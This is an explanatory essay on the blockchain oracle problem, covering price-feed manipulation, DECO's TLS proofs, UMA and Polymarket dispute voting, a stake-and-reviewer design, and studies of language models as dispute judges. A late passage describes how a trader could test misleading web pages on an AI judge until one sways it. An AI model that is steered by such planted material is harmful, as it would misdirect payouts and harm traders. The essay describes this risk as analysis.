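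One remedy is to use an average over time. If the coin trades at 1 euro for 58 minutes and at 10 euros for two, the hourly average is only 1.30 euros. But the average also responds slowly to a real collapse. Ten minutes after the coin falls permanently from 1 euro to 20 cents, the hourly average is still 87 cents, and the program keeps lending as if the coin were worth that much. Caldarelli notes more generally that an outlier may be right and an average wrong.

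Price feeds also settle bets on prices. Someone who has bet a million dollars that a coin will be above a certain price at noon can gain by pushing it above that price at 11.59. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of this kind of manipulation in markets that settle by Chainlink's feeds. Users of a feed therefore rely on the nodes, on whoever selects them, and on trading being heavy enough that moving the price costs more than it brings in.

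### Proofs that a website sent the data

A committee can look up the price of ether but not Alice's bank balance, which only she and the bank can see. If a lending contract requires proof that she has 50,000 euros, a screenshot isn't enough because it is easy to fake. TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, doesn't provide that proof either, because once the connection is open, Alice's computer and the bank's use the same secret keys to authenticate messages. Alice could therefore write a false message and authenticate it exactly as the bank would.

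Town Crier, an oracle that Chainlink took over in 2018, avoids this problem by using secure hardware. A program in a sealed part of an Intel processor fetches the page and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Users then have to trust the chip, and researchers have found attacks on such processors. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that using several chips protects against false data but not against leaks, since a single broken chip can expose Alice's password.

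DECO needs no special hardware and no help from the website, because the connection looks like an ordinary visit to the bank. Alice shares her side of the connection with a verifier. Each holds part of the key that authenticates the bank's messages, so neither can forge one alone. Alice has to commit to the bank's reply before the verifier releases its part of the key, so she can't change the reply once she has the whole key.

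Alice can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, she could show that her balance is above 40,000 euros without showing the balance. The proof also has to cover where the figure appears on the page, or she could pass off her credit limit as her balance. In tests with an older version of TLS, the connection and the query took less than 6 seconds, and the proofs took 3 to 13 seconds.

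The design still relies on two trusted parties, the website and a verifier. Zhang and colleagues assume that the website is honest and treat whatever it sends as true. The verifier acts for the smart contract, which can't take part in the exchange itself. If Alice bribes the verifier, the two can combine their parts of the key and forge the bank's reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several oracle nodes and requiring a majority to agree. This brings back the committee, though Alice's data stay private even if every node is corrupt.

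Relying on the source is often reasonable. Caldarelli gives the example of MIT, which signs its digital diplomas. Anyone can put a fake diploma on a ledger, but only MIT can add its signature, and hardly anyone worries that MIT would forge its own degrees. But since the diploma is convincing almost entirely because of the signature, it would be just as convincing in an email.

*Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) recommends that every such project publish a "trust model", a document explaining how the project checks and transmits data, why nobody involved gains by cheating, and when the system might fail. Its example is a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that wanted to protect its cheese from counterfeiters. Because the cooperative could have entered anything, it records only cheeses whose origin an outside certification body has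 confirmed. A consultant uploads the records, and customers scan a code on the packaging.

Customers trust the certification body, the consultant and the code on the packet, and a counterfeiter can copy the code. The certification body could publish the same list on its own website.

### A reviewer above the voters

A website can't settle a bet whose rules need interpreting, so Polymarket has UMA's token holders vote on the outcome. But when they approved a false answer about the Ukrainian minerals deal, nobody could punish them or repay the traders. After comparing existing designs, Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote and adding a reviewer who could do both.

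| How a bet gets settled | Example | Questions it can settle | How often the operator steps in | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic data feed | Chainlink | Those with a suitable feed | Rarely | The feed's nodes and their sources |
| Operator finds the answer | Kalshi | Nearly any | For every market | The operator |
| Outsiders propose, operator rules on challenges | Reality.eth | Nearly any | For challenged markets | The operator |
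| Outsiders propose, token holders vote | UMA, Augur, ASTRAEA | Nearly any | Rarely | The token holders |
| The same, with a reviewer for appeals | Liu and colleagues' design | Nearly any | Only on appeal | The voters on payouts, the reviewer on penalties |

Liu and colleagues rate the operator's designs as safe from manipulation because the operator would correct any manipulation. This assumes an honest and competent operator, an assumption that people who choose token votes want to avoid. They also say that neither Augur nor UMA offers recourse based on the truth, although Augur's fork can leave liars with worthless tokens.

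In this design, a challenged market goes to a vote only if voters commit a stake of at least *π*/*α*. Here *π* is the most that anyone could gain from a false answer, estimated from the money still bet on the market, and *α* is the share of the vote that decides the outcome, which is 65 per cent at UMA. If 650,000 dollars are bet on whether a ship reaches Rotterdam, voters must commit at least 1 million. Anyone who forces a false answer controls at least 650,000 dollars of that stake and stands to lose all of it, so the attack can't make a profit.

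Voters may use the same stake to back several markets. Suppose a voter with 1 million dollars at stake backs three markets, and cheating in each would bring in 500,000 dollars. Cheating in one market would lose the voter money, but cheating in all three would bring in 1.5 million dollars and cost only 1 million. The protocol therefore divides each market's required stake among its voters, adds up each voter's shares, and postpones some markets if any voter's total is more than that voter could lose.

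A market pays out as soon as the vote decides it, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a while afterwards so that anyone who thinks the answer was false can post a bond and appeal. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who supported the false answer lose their stake and their reward. The payout stands, and the confiscated stake goes towards compensating the traders. It should normally be enough, because it is at least as large as the amount bet on the market.

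### Paying voters to look

A large stake deters lying but doesn't give anyone a reason to spend twenty minutes reading a market's rules. UMA fines non-voters in proportion to their stake, regardless of how long the question takes to check. Liu and colleagues instead offer a fixed reward for each market, which voters share in proportion to the stake they commit.

Suppose a market needs 100,000 dollars of stake, and checking the answer costs each voter 1 dollar's worth of time. Anna has 80,000 dollars of stake, Ben 40,000 and Clara 5,000. A reward of 3 dollars, split in proportion to stake, is enough to secure the market. Anna gets 2 dollars and Ben gets 1, which just covers his cost, so both take part. Clara stays out because her share would be only 12 cents.

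Even for a single market, deciding whether a given reward can bring in enough voters is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Liu and colleagues use a quicker procedure that adds voters starting with those who need the least reward per dollar of stake, then searches for the smallest reward at which this brings in enough. For several markets at once, they rely on the largest voters and pay them enough to take part even if everyone else joins and dilutes the reward, which costs more.

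The test of the single-market method used 3,029 Polymarket markets that traders had challenged before June 2026. The stakes came from UMA's records, and the possible gain came from the value of outstanding bets on each market when it was challenged. Nobody knows what voters spend on checking, so these costs were drawn at random around three averages, with 1,000 draws per market.

| Average cost of checking | What it stands for | Reward that was enough for 99% of admitted markets |
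|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A check with AI tools | About $20 |
| $1 | About 5 minutes of human work | About $120 |
| $4 | About 20 minutes of human work | About $480 |

All three rewards are smaller than the 750-dollar bond that the losing side of a UMA dispute typically forfeits, so the bond could pay for them.

The rewards are probably too low. The model leaves out the cost of locking up stake after the vote. At 10 per cent a year, locking up 1 million dollars for the simulation's 48 hours costs about 550 dollars. People who already hold UMA's tokens would accept less, but they might still want more than 20 or 120 dollars. The model also assumes that every voter checks the evidence and learns the right answer, so it excludes those who copy a large holder's announcement on Discord. It also leaves out bets made elsewhere on the same event.

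The rewards are small partly because the method often needs only one or two large voters. That is efficient, but one or two votes are hardly the judgement of a crowd. The threat of review keeps these voters honest, and the proof that cheating is unprofitable assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always rules correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and use voting to reduce how often the trusted party has to act.

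The reviewer may also influence the votes that nobody appeals. On an unclear question, voters who can lose their stake will care more about what the reviewer would decide than about their own reading of the rules. UMA's voters already behave like this when Polymarket posts a note on a disputed market. Liu and colleagues limit their guarantee to questions with a definite answer, so it wouldn't cover the dispute over Zelensky's suit.

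In 24 of the 3,029 markets, the combined stake of all voters was less than the design required. Liu and colleagues suggest sending such markets straight to the reviewer. These markets have a great deal of money at stake compared with what voters could lose, so users would be trusting the reviewer alone in the cases where a false answer would be worth most.

### Language models as judges

A reviewer costs money and may be biased, so several groups have tried using language models instead. UMA has a bot that costs about half a cent per answer, according to Kota, and can reply "too early" when it lacks evidence.

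Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets with final results. They told each model to search only for information from before UMA's decision and to apply the market's rules. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

| Model | Matched UMA's result | Share of 259 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 | 89.58% |
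| Qwen Max | 231 | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 203 | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 185 | 71.43% |

The best models were also consistent. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 per cent of the markets.

These figures measure agreement with UMA, which can itself be wrong. A model that answered "Yes" on the minerals deal would have been counted as correct, even though that ruling was false. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with UMA in 27 markets, and without an independent judgement of those markets, nobody can tell how many of the mistakes were the model's and how many were UMA's. Those markets would be the most worth examining, since a second judge is useful only when it disagrees with the first for good reasons.

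Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would follow. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, on a sample where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules does little to predict them. If so, clearer rules may prevent fewer disputes than their advocates hope.

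Kota tested whether several models do better than one, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed after May 2025 and taking Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers. For each question, the same search results, ten at most, went to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model, which is called GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables. In one arrangement the models voted separately, and in the other each saw the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

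The best single model was right 82.42 per cent of the time. The models were right 83.43 per cent of the time when they voted separately, with more confident answers given more weight, but only 76.11 per cent when they voted after a debate. If they had made mistakes independently, a simple majority of three would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. But they tended to fail on the same questions, and Llama was wrong on 77 per cent of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

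In Kota's study, something other than the debate must explain most of the accuracy gap between debate and the other arrangement. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which doesn't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models in the debate were already less accurate before they saw one another's reasoning. When all three agreed at the outset, they were right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the other arrangement, although both were supposed to begin in the same way.

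When all three models agreed and were highly confident, they were right on 97.87 per cent of questions, or all but 12 of 563. When they split two to one, they were right 57.82 per cent of the time. An oracle could settle the first group, 47 per cent of the questions, automatically and send the rest to human arbitrators, though 12 wrong payouts in 563 would still be a lot for an exchange.

The models in both studies were released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Much stronger models have replaced them, so the scores probably understate what a language model could do now. Some of the mistakes look easy to fix. All three of Kota's models answered that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the search results they received mentioned it. A model that can keep searching would probably get this right.

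### What a better model can't fix

Caldarelli doubts that AI can solve the oracle problem however good it gets, and writes that it "does not remove the need for trust; it redistributes it". Part of the argument is that a language model may answer differently each time, so the machines that keep a ledger might disagree if each ran one. Somebody has to run the model elsewhere and report its answer, which takes another oracle. Running several models helps less than one would expect if they have learned from similar data and make the same mistakes, as Kota's figures suggest they do.

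A model that reads news reports, sensor readings or company filings can compare them and flag oddities, but if they are all false, its answer will be false too. Caldarelli also warns that people can feed a model material designed to mislead it. A trader with a large bet could find out which model will judge the question and privately test misleading web pages on it until one works, which would be harder to do with human voters.

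Better models weaken the technical part of Caldarelli's argument, since they make fewer mistakes and give more consistent answers. The part about evidence applies equally to a human judge, who can't see inside the camera seller's parcel either. So Caldarelli is right that AI doesn't solve the oracle problem, but for public facts such as election results it may replace a panel of voters at a tiny fraction of the price.

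Users of an AI judge would have to trust whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions and selects its search tool. If that person publishes all three and saves the evidence, anyone can run the case again, so that person has less discretion than a human reviewer. Many of the designs that Caldarelli surveys still rely on people in the end. Supra, for example, requires the operators of its AI agents to put down a stake, and it passes a question to human arbiters or a vote when the agents can't agree.

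### What the ledger and the stake still do

When a reviewer has the last word, the voters beneath it save little work. At twenty minutes each, which is Liu and colleagues' highest estimate, one person could have checked all 3,323 votes UMA held before June 2026 in about 28 working weeks. At two hours each, the job would have taken three or four people a year, which Polymarket could easily have afforded.

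The voters and their stake matter more as a limit on the reviewer. In Liu and colleagues' design, the reviewer acts only when somebody appeals, and it can take a voter's deposit but can't reverse a payout or touch the traders' money. A dishonest reviewer could take honest voters' deposits, and fear of this might sway later votes, but it couldn't quietly settle a market in its own favour. Markets that go straight to the reviewer lack this protection.

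The stake also provides money for compensation. A trader cheated by nine anonymous wallets has nobody to sue, but the reviewer can order that the trader be paid from the wallets' deposits. A licensed exchange can compensate the trader from its own funds, and a court can make it pay.

On the ledger, a smart contract holds the bets, so the worst a corrupt reviewer can do is give a wrong ruling. Some darknet markets held customers' money themselves, and their operators stole all of it. The ledger also keeps a public record of every vote and penalty. An exchange could come close to both protections by keeping customers' money at a separate bank and publishing signed, time-stamped rulings, but its customers would have to trust the bank, and the bank would have to accept them.
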